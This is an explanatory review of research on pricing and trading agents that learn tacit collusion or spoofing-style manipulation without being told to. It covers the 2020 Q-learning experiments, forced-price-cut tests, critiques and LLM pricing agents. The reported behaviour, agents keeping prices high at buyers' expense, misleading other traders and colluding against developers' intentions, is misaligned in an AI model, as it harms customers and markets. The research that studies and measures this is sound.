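# Learning agents that discover collusion or manipulation without being told to

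## What it means for an agent to discover collusion or manipulation

Collusion is conduct by which firms that are supposed to compete jointly keep their prices high, at their customers' expense. Market manipulation is trading conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price. The law on both developed around people who planned what they did. But a software agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions on somebody's behalf) may be given a goal such as earning profit and end up acting as a cartel member or a manipulator would, though nobody asked it to.

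*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and open conflict. It notes that systems may collude against their developers' intentions because colluding is advantageous.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two online booksellers each buy pricing software that experiments with pricing rules and keeps the profitable ones. Neither manager understands the software or knows that the other has bought any. Profits dip slightly at first, then prices and profits rise together, and both managers are happy to keep the software. Harrington assumes that this can happen and leaves open how easily it happens in real markets.

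### How an agent learns a price

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and repeat more often those that brought more reward. In a pricing problem the agent observes a state (say, the prices both sellers charged in the last round), picks an action (its next price) and receives a reward (the profit that follows). Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Its objective is the quantity that training pushes upward, usually the expected value of

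π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …

where π₀ is profit now, π₁ profit in the next round, and so on. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts: one euro in the next round is worth δ euros today. The agent also has to explore, which means sometimes choosing prices that look bad, because it has no other way to find out what they earn.

The objective specifies a quantity to maximise but not how to maximise it, and the search covers every policy the agent can represent, without reference to competition or law. An agent that remembers the last round's prices can represent "charge the high price as long as my rival did". If that policy earns more than constant price-cutting, and the agent happens to try it when the rival's behaviour makes it profitable, training will strengthen it. The agent needs very little information for this. In the simulations in *Convergence to collusion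 in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), agents see only market prices and their own profits, and some pairs still settle on high prices with punishments that make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

Some pairs of learning agents discover collusion, but not all do. An agent alone in a stable environment can, under known conditions, learn the best policy. When two agents learn at once, each one's environment changes as the other learns. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment with Q-learning sellers that set off much of the current debate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they stress that no general theorem guarantees that such a pair will settle on stable policies, let alone good ones. Researchers therefore have to run the agents and inspect the results.

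### Prices and collusion

The competitive price, which game theorists call the one-round Nash equilibrium, is the price at which no seller gains in a single round by changing only its own price. It can be well above cost when products differ. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profits. In the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues built, and that many later studies copied, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

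Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whether it results from collusion or from some other, possibly innocent, cause. Harrington gives the example of a group of firms that lobby the government for a price floor.

Collusion is explicit when rivals communicate and agree to raise prices. It is tacit when they sustain high prices without communicating, because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, concede that "tacit coordination" might suit lawyers better, since the conduct need not involve collusion in the legal sense at all. (What counts as an agreement in law is a separate matter.)

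Economists usually explain sustained high prices by a reward-punishment strategy, a policy that keeps prices high while rivals do the same and cuts them for a time after a rival undercuts. Harrington defines collusion as the use of such a strategy.

### A pricing game with numbers

Two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round. The table gives their profits, seller A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
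|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A prices low | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose A and B meet once. If B prices high, A earns 14 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 6 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. A earns more by pricing low either way, and the same holds for B, so in the competitive outcome both price low and earn 6 each. In the monopoly outcome both price high and earn 10 each, since no other pair of prices yields a joint profit as large as 20.

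Now let them meet again and again, and let both follow a simple rule: price high until somebody prices low, then price low forever. A seller that sticks to the high price earns 10 in every round, worth 10/(1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once and 6 in every round after that, worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, so

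δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

Sticking to the high price is worth 100 and undercutting 68 when δ = 0.9, but when δ falls to 0.3, undercutting is worth more, at about 16.6 compared with 14.3. The threat of a price war is also credible, because once the war starts, each seller's best reply to the other's low price is to price low too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the threshold in a general two-seller market is likewise the gain from undercutting divided by the gap between the undercutter's profit and the competitive profit.

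Sustaining collusion with milder punishments requires more patience. If the price war lasts one round and then both return to the high price, the undercutter gains 4 today and loses 4 tomorrow, so the threat deters no one whose δ is below 1. A two-round war deters undercutting when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. Collusion also requires more patience when there are more rivals. For sellers of identical products who share the market equally, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n firms, which rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three.

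These thresholds are low by the standards of real business. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per round, and a shop that reprices daily discounts the future far less than that. The hard part is coordinating on high prices in the first place. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory explains little about how an industry does this or which high prices it settles on. Human cartels coordinate by talking, and the experiments test whether learning agents can do so without communicating.

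### High prices without collusion

In the same game, a high price can also persist because an agent has failed to learn a more profitable response. Suppose two agents have no memory, so neither can react to what the other did last round, and both always price high. Each earns 10. Either could earn 14 in every round by switching to low, with no retaliation to fear, but neither has learned this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such prices "spurious" collusion and reserve "genuine" for those that the prospect of retaliation protects.

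A common yardstick, the profit gain, cannot separate the two. Its formula is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

with all profits per seller, so that 0 marks the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. If both sellers price high in three rounds out of four and low in the fourth, each averages 9, and Δ = (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. Two sellers who fear each other's punishment could produce that 0.75. So could two bad learners.

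Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from a punishment strategy or a learning failure, so some economists look only at the outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) presents this view alongside Harrington's and uses "algorithmic collusion" for high prices of any origin. Keppo and colleagues add that nobody can inspect the reasoning of human executives either. The reasons to care about the mechanism are mostly practical. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would soon discard software that grossly fails to optimise, so high prices caused by learning failures should not last. The remedies also differ, because a better learner will discover the missed price cut and end a learning failure, but the same improvement could strengthen a punishment strategy.

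The boundary is not always clear, however. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand by ordinary statistics and maximise only current profit. The model rules out every channel for collusion, yet prices still repeatedly spend time at collusive levels. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes "naive collusion", in which learning sellers lock in high prices without punishment, so a test for punishment would miss them. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a price drop after an undercut does not by itself establish a punishment scheme, which must respond to departures from a set path and make them unprofitable. They found Q-learning sellers whose high prices survived even though a well-chosen departure would have been profitable.

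### Market manipulation

An agent can manipulate a market alone, as long as there is somebody to mislead. *Article 12 Market manipulation* of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers transactions, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. The Austrian regulator FMA explains in *Market manipulation* that even an order that never leads to a trade can count as manipulation.

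The textbook case is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that others misread supply or demand. Suppose a share trades at 100 and an agent wants to buy. It posts large sell orders just above the market. Other traders think supply has increased and lower their own prices to 99.90. The agent buys at 99.90 and cancels the sell orders. Posting, buying and cancelling are all ordinary actions that a trading agent must have available, and only the sequence is abusive. A reward based on trading profit does not mark that sequence as abusive. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) credits a 2022 experiment by Byrd with showing that a capable learner can discover spoofing inadvertently, provided that other traders in the market read the order book. Without such traders, fake orders would mislead no one and so earn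 nothing.

The definition of spoofing requires that the trader intend to cancel the order, and it is unclear what would count as intent in a learned policy. Some legal rules require guilty intent, while others depend mainly on the effect. Outside financial markets, the word "manipulation" is used even more loosely. For AI systems that influence people, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes considering incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which helps somewhat in assessing an agent that lies to a customer to close a sale.

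### Four degrees of "not being told"

The weakest claim is that the designers' code and instructions don't mention cooperating with rivals or misleading other traders. This leaves open where the conduct came from.

A stronger claim is that the agent learned the conduct by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of the market and using only its own record of actions and rewards. Calvano and colleagues make this claim about their Q-learning sellers. It is hard to dispute, because those agents begin with only a table of rough profit estimates and could only have learned a strategy from experience. Their designers did still choose the memory, the discount factor and the permitted prices.

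Language models can rarely meet that standard because, as Keppo and colleagues point out, their training text includes textbook treatments of oligopoly. A model may apply that knowledge unprompted, but it did not come up with the idea itself. Prior knowledge may also make the process much faster. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed around 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting, whereas pairs of language models in Keppo and colleagues' experiment took about 195, though the two studies define settling differently.

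Finally, a loosely worded goal can encourage collusion or manipulation without naming it. Keppo and colleagues told their models how heavily to weigh future profit. Pairs given a discount factor of 0.95 ended about 22 per cent above the competitive price, and pairs given a discount factor of 0 ended at it. The researchers never told the models to collude, but the discount factor they stated in the prompt determined whether prices were high. An instruction to maximise profit at any cost would encourage collusion more strongly, and it would be hard to call the result spontaneous.

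Because these degrees can overlap, a report that an agent colluded or manipulated "without being told to" establishes little by itself. Readers also need to know whether the conduct is collusion or manipulation or only has similar results, and what in the set-up produced it: the objective, the memory, the exploration method, the training text, the wording of the goal, or the other participants. Experimenters can test for the cause by removing one ingredient at a time. When Calvano and colleagues removed their sellers' memory, and with it any means of punishing a price cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

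## The 2020 experiment with Q-learning sellers

For years before 2020, researchers had let Q-learning programs compete in simulated markets, and the programs had often ended up charging high prices. Most of that work measured only the outcome. Calvano and colleagues also examined how each trained program would respond if its rival cut its price.

### The learning rule

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well from then on. After each round the seller revises a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

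new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose the cell holds 150, the seller earns 10, and the highest value in the row for the next situation is 160. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. Based on this round alone, the cell should hold 10 + 0.95 × 160 = 162. The seller moves the value 15 per cent of the way from 150 to 162, so the new value is 0.85 × 150 + 0.15 × 162 = 151.8.

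The last term in the rule makes collusion learnable. If a price cut today leads to a situation in which the rival charges low prices, the best value in that situation will be poor, which reduces the value in the cell for the price cut. The seller can therefore learn to avoid price cuts that trigger retaliation without being programmed to do so. But information spreads slowly because the table changes one cell at a time, and the seller has to visit each cell many times.

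### The market and the training

Each of two sellers offers one product, which costs 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a standard "logit" demand formula. With the authors' baseline settings, seller 1's sales are

e^{4(2 − p₁)} / (e^{4(2 − p₁)} + e^{4(2 − p₂)} + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. If both charge the competitive price of about 1.47, each sells to roughly 47 per cent of buyers and 6 per cent buy nothing. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, 27 per cent buy nothing.

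The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, just below the competitive price, and 1.97, just above the monopoly price. They remember only the last round's two prices, so each seller's table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations and has 3,375 cells. The starting values are the profits a seller could expect against a rival that picks prices at random.

At first both sellers pick prices at random. In round t a seller charges a random price with probability e^{−βt}, and otherwise charges the price with the highest value in the current row. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of the exploration parameter β with each of 100 values of the learning rate α, and looked most closely at β = 0.000004 with α = 0.15. With these settings, the chance of a random price is still about 14 per cent after 500,000 rounds and falls below 2 per cent after a million. A seller visits each cell about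 20 times through random exploration alone, after which the cell's starting value makes up less than 4 per cent of its estimate.

A pair of sellers counted as settled, and their session ended, once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Sessions had a limit of a billion rounds, but nearly all settled before that. The average of 850,000 rounds given earlier is for the middle of the parameter grid. Across the whole grid, the average ranged from about 400,000 to several million.

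### Profits and best replies

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole grid. At the setting studied most closely, it averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions. Prices often settled at 1.78, only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Even so, the profit gain at that price is about 87 per cent by the demand formula, because profit changes little near its peak.

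Both sellers settled on constant prices in 64 per cent of the sessions, but the two prices were the same in fewer than half of those. The other sessions ended in price cycles, mostly of two rounds. The authors think these prices may have been cycling around a target that was not among the 15 available prices.

To check whether the sellers could have earned more, the researchers froze one seller's final policy, calculated the best possible reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other seller had learned. In 50.5 per cent of sessions at the chosen setting, each seller was playing a best reply to the other, at least in the situations that came up. The other sessions came close. On average, sellers earned about 0.2 per cent less than they would have with a best reply, often because they had picked the grid price just above or just below the ideal one.

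The sellers did less well in situations that never arose once prices had settled. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard from game theory, requires a best reply in every situation, including the middle of a price war. The sellers almost never met it, though on average across all situations they fell short of a best reply by under 2 per cent.

### The forced price cut

These checks show that a price cut would rarely have been profitable, but not why. To find out, a further test started each trained pair at its settled prices and forced one seller, for a single round, to charge the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the forced seller returned to its own policy in the next round.

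When two sellers have settled at a price of 1.78, the most profitable one-round cut is to about 1.6, which by the demand formula raises the undercutter's profit in that round by about 10 per cent. One round later, the rival drops its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The undercutter, now free to choose again, charges slightly more than the rival, around 1.55, and earns over 20 per cent less than before the cut. Both prices then climb, usually returning to 1.78 within five to seven rounds.

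The seller that undercut its rival lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits over the whole episode. With δ = 0.95, a single round is worth only 5 per cent of the total, so the loss was well over half a round's profit. Undercutting was unprofitable in about 95 per cent of cases.

A seller that remembers only one round can carry out a punishment lasting six because each seller chooses its next price based on the last pair of prices. After a round at the high prices, both sellers charge them again. If one seller charges a low price, both charge low prices in the next round, then slightly higher ones, and so on until they return to the high prices. The researchers traced these sequences from all 225 possible pairs of prices. In 92 per cent of sessions, every sequence ended at the original prices.

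The sellers' response to small price cuts suggests punishment rather than a stable system drifting back to its resting point. When one seller was forced to cut its price by only a step or two, both sellers went lower still in the next round before recovering. A simple drift back would not overshoot like this. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Across the parameter grid, settings with harsher punishments also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

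The authors never observed sellers punishing a price cut with the "price low forever" rule from the earlier two-seller example. They explain this by the way the sellers trained. The sellers explored at random so often that one would soon have cut its price by accident, and under that rule both would then have kept their prices low permanently. Policies that restart cooperation survive such accidents. The punishments are also milder than they could be, since prices stay above the competitive level throughout.

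### Sellers without memory or patience

If fear of punishment holds the prices up, they should fall when punishment becomes impossible, as it does for sellers without memory. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues report a profit gain of 18.5 per cent for such sellers, against 85 per cent for those with a one-round memory. Part of even that 18.5 per cent comes from the price grid. The exact competitive price is not among the 15 options, and two sellers that both charge the next price up already have a profit gain of about 12 per cent. (These sellers have only 15 cells to fill in, so the authors let exploration fade much faster, and the pairs settled in about 5,000 rounds.)

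Impatience should have a similar effect, as in the earlier two-seller example. As the authors lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell smoothly to 16 per cent. When they lowered δ further, the gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. They suspect this rise is a side effect of the learning rule, in which δ also affects how fast new information replaces old.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that their sellers learn to compete, at least approximately, when competition is the only rational course. If so, the high prices in the main experiment come from something the sellers learned.

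### Why high prices alone prove nothing

An older experiment shows why they went to this trouble. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) studied firms that choose how much to produce, where total output determines the price. Producing less in such a market raises the price. Waltman and Kaymak counted any joint profit above the competitive level as collusion, and found it nearly everywhere, including among firms with no memory.

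Waltman's doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints the article and gives the figures. The table shows average joint profits at a learning rate of 0.5. The highest possible joint profit is 324 in every row.

| Firms | Competitive level | No memory | Memory, short-sighted | Memory, far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 288.0 | 314.7 | 314.2 | 318.0 |
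| 4 | 207.4 | 301.4 | 284.2 | 277.5 |
| 6 | 158.7 | 296.3 | 274.5 | 288.5 |

With two firms, memory and foresight together raised profits a little. With four or six firms, those without memory earned the most, which punishment cannot explain.

Waltman and Kaymak offer another mechanism, which is easiest to follow with their demand curve and only two output levels. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4. Each firm earns 144 if both produce 12, the competitive quantity, and 160 if both produce 10. If one produces 10 and the other 12, the first earns 140 and the second earns 168.

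Both firms start at 12, each with a value of 144 for producing 12 and 140 for producing 10. If both happen to try 10 in the same round, each earns 160, and with a learning rate of 0.5 its value for 10 rises to 150. That is more than 144, so both stay at 10. An experiment by one firm is enough to end this state, while reaching it took two at once. It still tends to last, because these firms experiment less often when the gap between their two values is large. The gap is about 4 at the competitive output of 12, and about 16 once the firms have spent some time at 10. With the parameter that governs experimentation set at 2, the chance that both firms try 10 together is about 1.4 per cent per round, and the chance that either one abandons it is under 0.1 per cent. The firms therefore spend most of their time at the more profitable output of 10, although either could earn 168 by switching to 12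 for as long as the other stayed at 10.

The result depends on how the firms explore. Waltman and Kaymak report that firms with a fixed chance of experimenting mostly end up at the competitive output. This may be why the memoryless sellers in the 2020 experiment kept prices close to the competitive level, because their chance of trying a random price fell over time but did not depend on the values in the table.

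Calvano and colleagues think profits like these look like a learning failure. They therefore treat the forced price cut, the best-reply check and the controls as the evidence of collusion, and use the profit gain only to measure its size.

### More sellers and less tidy markets

Early laboratory experiments with human sellers often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments found more collusion. The Q-learning sellers' profits fell more slowly as the number of sellers grew.

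| Sellers | Profit gain | All at a best reply | Rival's first price drop | Cut unprofitable | Length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 51% | 13% | 94% | 5.7 rounds |
| 3 | 64% | 18% | 8% | 88% | 11.7 rounds |
| 4 | 56% | 72% | 8% | 90% | 18.4 rounds |

Some of the decline is probably due to poorer learning. Adding a third seller enlarges each table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and adding a fourth enlarges it to over 750,000, but the amount of exploration in these runs stayed the same. With much more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers' profit gain rose to 75 per cent and their punishments became shorter and harsher. The share of sessions with mutual best replies follows no obvious pattern.

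Unequal costs had little effect on collusion, although economists usually expect them to make it harder. When one seller's cost was half the other's, the profit gain was still 76 per cent, and the less efficient seller took a disproportionate share of it. Random swings in demand reduced the profit gain to between 70 and 80 per cent, depending on the size of the swings.

Collusion weakened most when a third seller entered and left the market unpredictably. The profit gain fell below 60 per cent, and fewer than one session in ten ended with the sellers playing best replies to each other. A forced price cut was profitable more than half the time, so punishment explains much less of the high profits in this version.

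Calvano and colleagues also separated trained sellers and matched them with new partners. The profit gain immediately dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a seller had learned was specific to its old rival. The new pairs nearly returned to the old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. This is relevant to whether firms could train pricing software in private before releasing it. The researchers list slow learning and the use of identical algorithms among their open problems.

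### Sellers that take turns

In the 2020 experiment, both sellers set their prices at the same time, which real pricing programs seldom do. In Klein's (2021) *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, two Q-learning sellers take turns instead, so each price lasts for two rounds. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

In this setting, a seller needs to know only the rival's current price. That price is still in force when the seller moves, so it directly affects the seller's profit, and the seller's response to it can also punish the rival. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, by contrast, had to respond to past prices that no longer affected anyone's profit.

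The competitive benchmark also changes when sellers take turns setting prices and care about future profits. Pricing at or just above cost is no longer stable, because a seller earns more by jumping to a high price and letting the rival follow. Klein therefore compares profits with those from the most competitive pattern that theory allows, a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises the price again. This sets a higher bar for calling profits supracompetitive.

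With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with profits above that benchmark and each seller playing a best reply. In 241 of these, the sellers had reached the price that maximizes their joint profit, 0.5, which earns each of them 0.125 per round. Klein then repeated the forced price cut on those 241 pairs. Undercutting to a price of one third earns a seller 0.222 for a round, but it set off a downward price spiral that cost the undercutter more than it had gained. After a few rounds of low prices, each pair jumped straight back to 0.5. Averaged over many runs, these jumps look like a gradual recovery.

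With 25 prices to choose from, the sellers cut their prices in small steps and then raised them sharply, over and over, much as petrol stations do in some cities. The same seller always raised its price first, while the other kept undercutting it and earned more. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but hardly any run ended with both sellers playing their best reply to the other. Klein's evidence for collusion in the strict sense therefore comes from the version with few prices.

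### Goods with a sell-by date

In both designs, the sellers keep setting prices indefinitely. An airline, however, has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure, and in theory this deadline rules out collusion. In the last round nobody can punish a price cut, so both sellers compete. Since they will compete in the last round whatever happens, neither can credibly threaten in the round before to punish a price cut, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first day of sales.

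Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, tested whether learning agents follow this logic. Two sellers with limited stock set prices over 20 rounds, after which the market reset. A table of Q-values that accounted for remaining stock would be far too large, so the agents used neural networks. One type, DQN, estimates Q-values with a network, and the other, PPO, adjusts its policy directly.

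Both PPO and DQN agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. On an index that runs from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly and penalizes uneven outcomes, PPO pairs averaged 0.43 and DQN pairs 0.23. Prices fell to the competitive level early in training, while the agents still acted largely at random. They rose only as the agents explored less and each one's rival became more predictable. The trained DQN pairs raised prices together over the first part of each 20-round season and undercut each other near the end. They had apparently learned that a late price cut goes unpunished, but had not extended that reasoning back to the first round. Both types colluded more in longer seasons, which leave more time for retaliation.

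The forced price cut gave a weaker result than in 2020. A DQN rival reacted only slightly, and the undercutter broke even over the season instead of losing money. Friedrich and colleagues still attribute the high prices to reward and punishment, because the agents learned to respond to a rival's lower price by lowering their own. But this punishment is a weak deterrent because it leaves the undercutter no worse off.

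## Do the Q-learning sellers really collude?

Researchers who rerun the 2020 experiment get the same high prices. Critics accept this result, but they doubt that a firm would ever benefit from the prices or that fear of retaliation keeps them high.

### Too slow and too much alike

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that at the 2020 sellers' discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 is less than a thousandth of its total discounted profit. The sellers take at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so the profits from collusion come far too late to make a meaningful difference to the discounted profit they are designed to maximize.

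The early rounds do count, but the sellers hardly learn in them. On average, they price at random in more than 164 of the first 165 rounds. Random pricing is profitable here because the designers placed nearly all 15 prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, so random prices average 1.70, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn about 22 per cent less than competitive pricing.

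Making the sellers more patient may not solve this problem. A discount factor of 0.999975 makes profits matter for about 400,000 rounds, but den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain falls as the discount factor gets very close to 1.

They also built a version with only two prices, high and low, which has just 256 possible pairs of strategies. The main collusive strategy is to price high after any round in which both sellers charged the same price, and low otherwise. While rivals still choose many prices at random, this strategy is not worth following, because a seller's price has little effect on what its rival charges next. It became an equilibrium only when the chance of a random price fell below 29 per cent, in round 12,308 at their settings. By then most sellers had learned to price low, and to stop doing so, both had to try the high price at random in the same round, often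 more than once. The chance of both trying it in a given round was 2.1 per cent at that point and less than 0.01 per cent by round 40,000. In the end 41 per cent of runs reached the collusive strategy, and more than half ended in no equilibrium. Both sellers nevertheless charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so collusive equilibria cannot account for all of the high pricing.

The objection that the sellers are identical is harder to answer. Both run the same program with the same settings, price list and starting values, and they start in the same round. Den Boer and colleagues asked whether a firm would choose that program, and tested it against Exp3, a standard learning rule that becomes more likely to pick prices that have been profitable. The table shows a firm's profit gain over the period it cares about, at a discount factor of 0.9999.

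| Firm's own program | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever of the two its rival uses, although two firms with Q-learning earn more than two with Exp3. The choice of software therefore has the same structure as the two-seller pricing game at the start, and each firm is tempted to defect by choosing Exp3. At a discount factor of 0.95 the differences nearly disappear, because there is no time to learn anything. The revised version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in June 2026, concludes that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

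Frick replies to the point about speed. One problem is that if a round lasts half an hour, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its face value, and no real firm discounts that steeply. Frick's sellers instead maximise average profit per round, using a method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates what each price is worth in each situation, and another chooses the prices. Each experience therefore changes the estimates for similar prices too, whereas a Q-learning seller updates only one cell of its table. The sellers also explore more in situations they know less well.

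Some pairs of these sellers reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if they reprice every hour. At that point, 36 per cent of the one-round price cuts that Frick forced on them were unprofitable. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because 41 per cent of forced cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Near that level, a cut gains little even if nobody punishes it. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, less than the 40 per cent that random pricing would earn on the same range. However, most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a per cent, so the sellers gave up very little by not making them.

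Frick's result weakens the objection about slowness, but the two sellers still run identical programs and start them at the same time. Frick takes the firms' choice of software as given.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares table-based Q-learning with the neural-network methods DQN and PPO in three simulated markets. The table-based sellers colluded most. DQN and PPO sellers generally ended nearer the competitive price, quickly outearned Q-learning sellers that had trained beforehand, and were less likely to price high when a DQN seller faced a PPO seller. This supports den Boer and colleagues' point about sellers using the same program. But better learners do not always compete. Frick's PPO sellers reached profit gains above 80 per cent in around 5,000 rounds by charging high prices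 whatever their rival did, and PPO pairs colluded more than DQN pairs in Friedrich and colleagues' market with limited stock.

### Is the punishment real?

The forced price cut was the main evidence of punishment in 2020. Den Boer and colleagues use another two-price example to show how it can mislead. Sellers A and B both price low after a round in which A alone priced low, and both price high after any other round.

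If A is forced to cut its price once, both sellers price low in the next round and return to the high price in the round after. With profits taken from the 2020 market, A gains 0.03 from the cut and loses 0.11 in the following round. Although this looks exactly like a punishment that works, B could undercut A in every round and earn 9 per cent more without A ever responding. Forcing B to cut its price would reveal the problem in this case, but in general a test has to cover every possible departure, including lasting cuts.

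Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran such a test on the 15-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, switched off all learning, and first repeated the forced cut. The cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, consistent with the earlier result.

Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which gives its rival more customers. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, from a base of 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then climbed back as they do after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same pattern. This result alone doesn't rule out punishment, since a strategy may in principle punish any departure from the agreed path, but no documented human cartel has punished a member for charging more.

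The return to high prices was just as unselective. The researchers followed the sellers' policies forward from each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices. In 914 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure and took the recovery to mean that cooperation restarts after a price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that if every starting point leads to the same outcome, the sellers would return to it after any disturbance. Even sellers with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for trained sellers.

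Finally, they calculated the most profitable reply to each seller's frozen policy, allowing for any sequence of prices. This reply earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the policy the partner had learned, and both sellers were already playing a best reply in only one pair. The punishment deters a seller from cutting its price once and then returning to normal, but it does not deter one that plans several moves ahead.

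This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions ended in mutual best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single change of price, after which the seller went back to its learned policy. If the earlier check did compare sellers with the best reply of any length, the two results conflict. A difference in training may explain part of the gap, because the new sellers trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. Five pairs trained by the 2020 stopping rule still left 10.4 per cent unearned, but that is a small sample.

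Some apparent punishment is also ordinary competition. When products differ, a seller usually earns the most by answering a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, even if it considers only its current profit. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) subtracted this ordinary reply from the rival's response to a forced price cut. Where the rival could detect the cut, the ordinary reply made up a third to a half of the response.

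The same correction can be applied to the 2020 figures. By the demand formula, the best one-round reply to an undercutter at 1.6 is about 1.53. The rivals in that experiment went to roughly 1.54, so their response to this deep cut shows no punishment beyond the best reply. After a small cut, to 1.74, they also went to 1.54, which is below the best one-round reply of about 1.59. The drop to 1.51 after a forced price rise is also well below the best one-round reply, which would be about 1.66. And a seller that always gave the best one-round reply would never have settled at 1.78. The learned policies therefore contain something more than short-sighted competition, though less than the forced cut seemed to show.

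### Sellers that change partners

If a seller has learned a general strategy for colluding, it should be able to use it with a new partner. In Calvano and colleagues' re-matching test, sellers colluded poorly with new partners, but they kept learning during the test, so the result reflected both what they had learned before and what they learned after re-matching. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning turned off. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, sellers averaged 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 with new ones. Matching sellers from pairs that had settled at the same price made no difference.

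Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had run this kind of test before, with 20 prices, and also saw prices fall to about the competitive level. They describe the sellers as overfitted: each had adapted so closely to one opponent that its policy was useless against another. When they let each seller remember only its own last price, prices stayed high after the change of opponent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the coordination to fading exploration. As random prices become rare, a pair of sellers visits fewer situations, and most of each seller's table stays poorly trained. A finer price grid should then weaken coordination, because the same amount of training has to cover more situations. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

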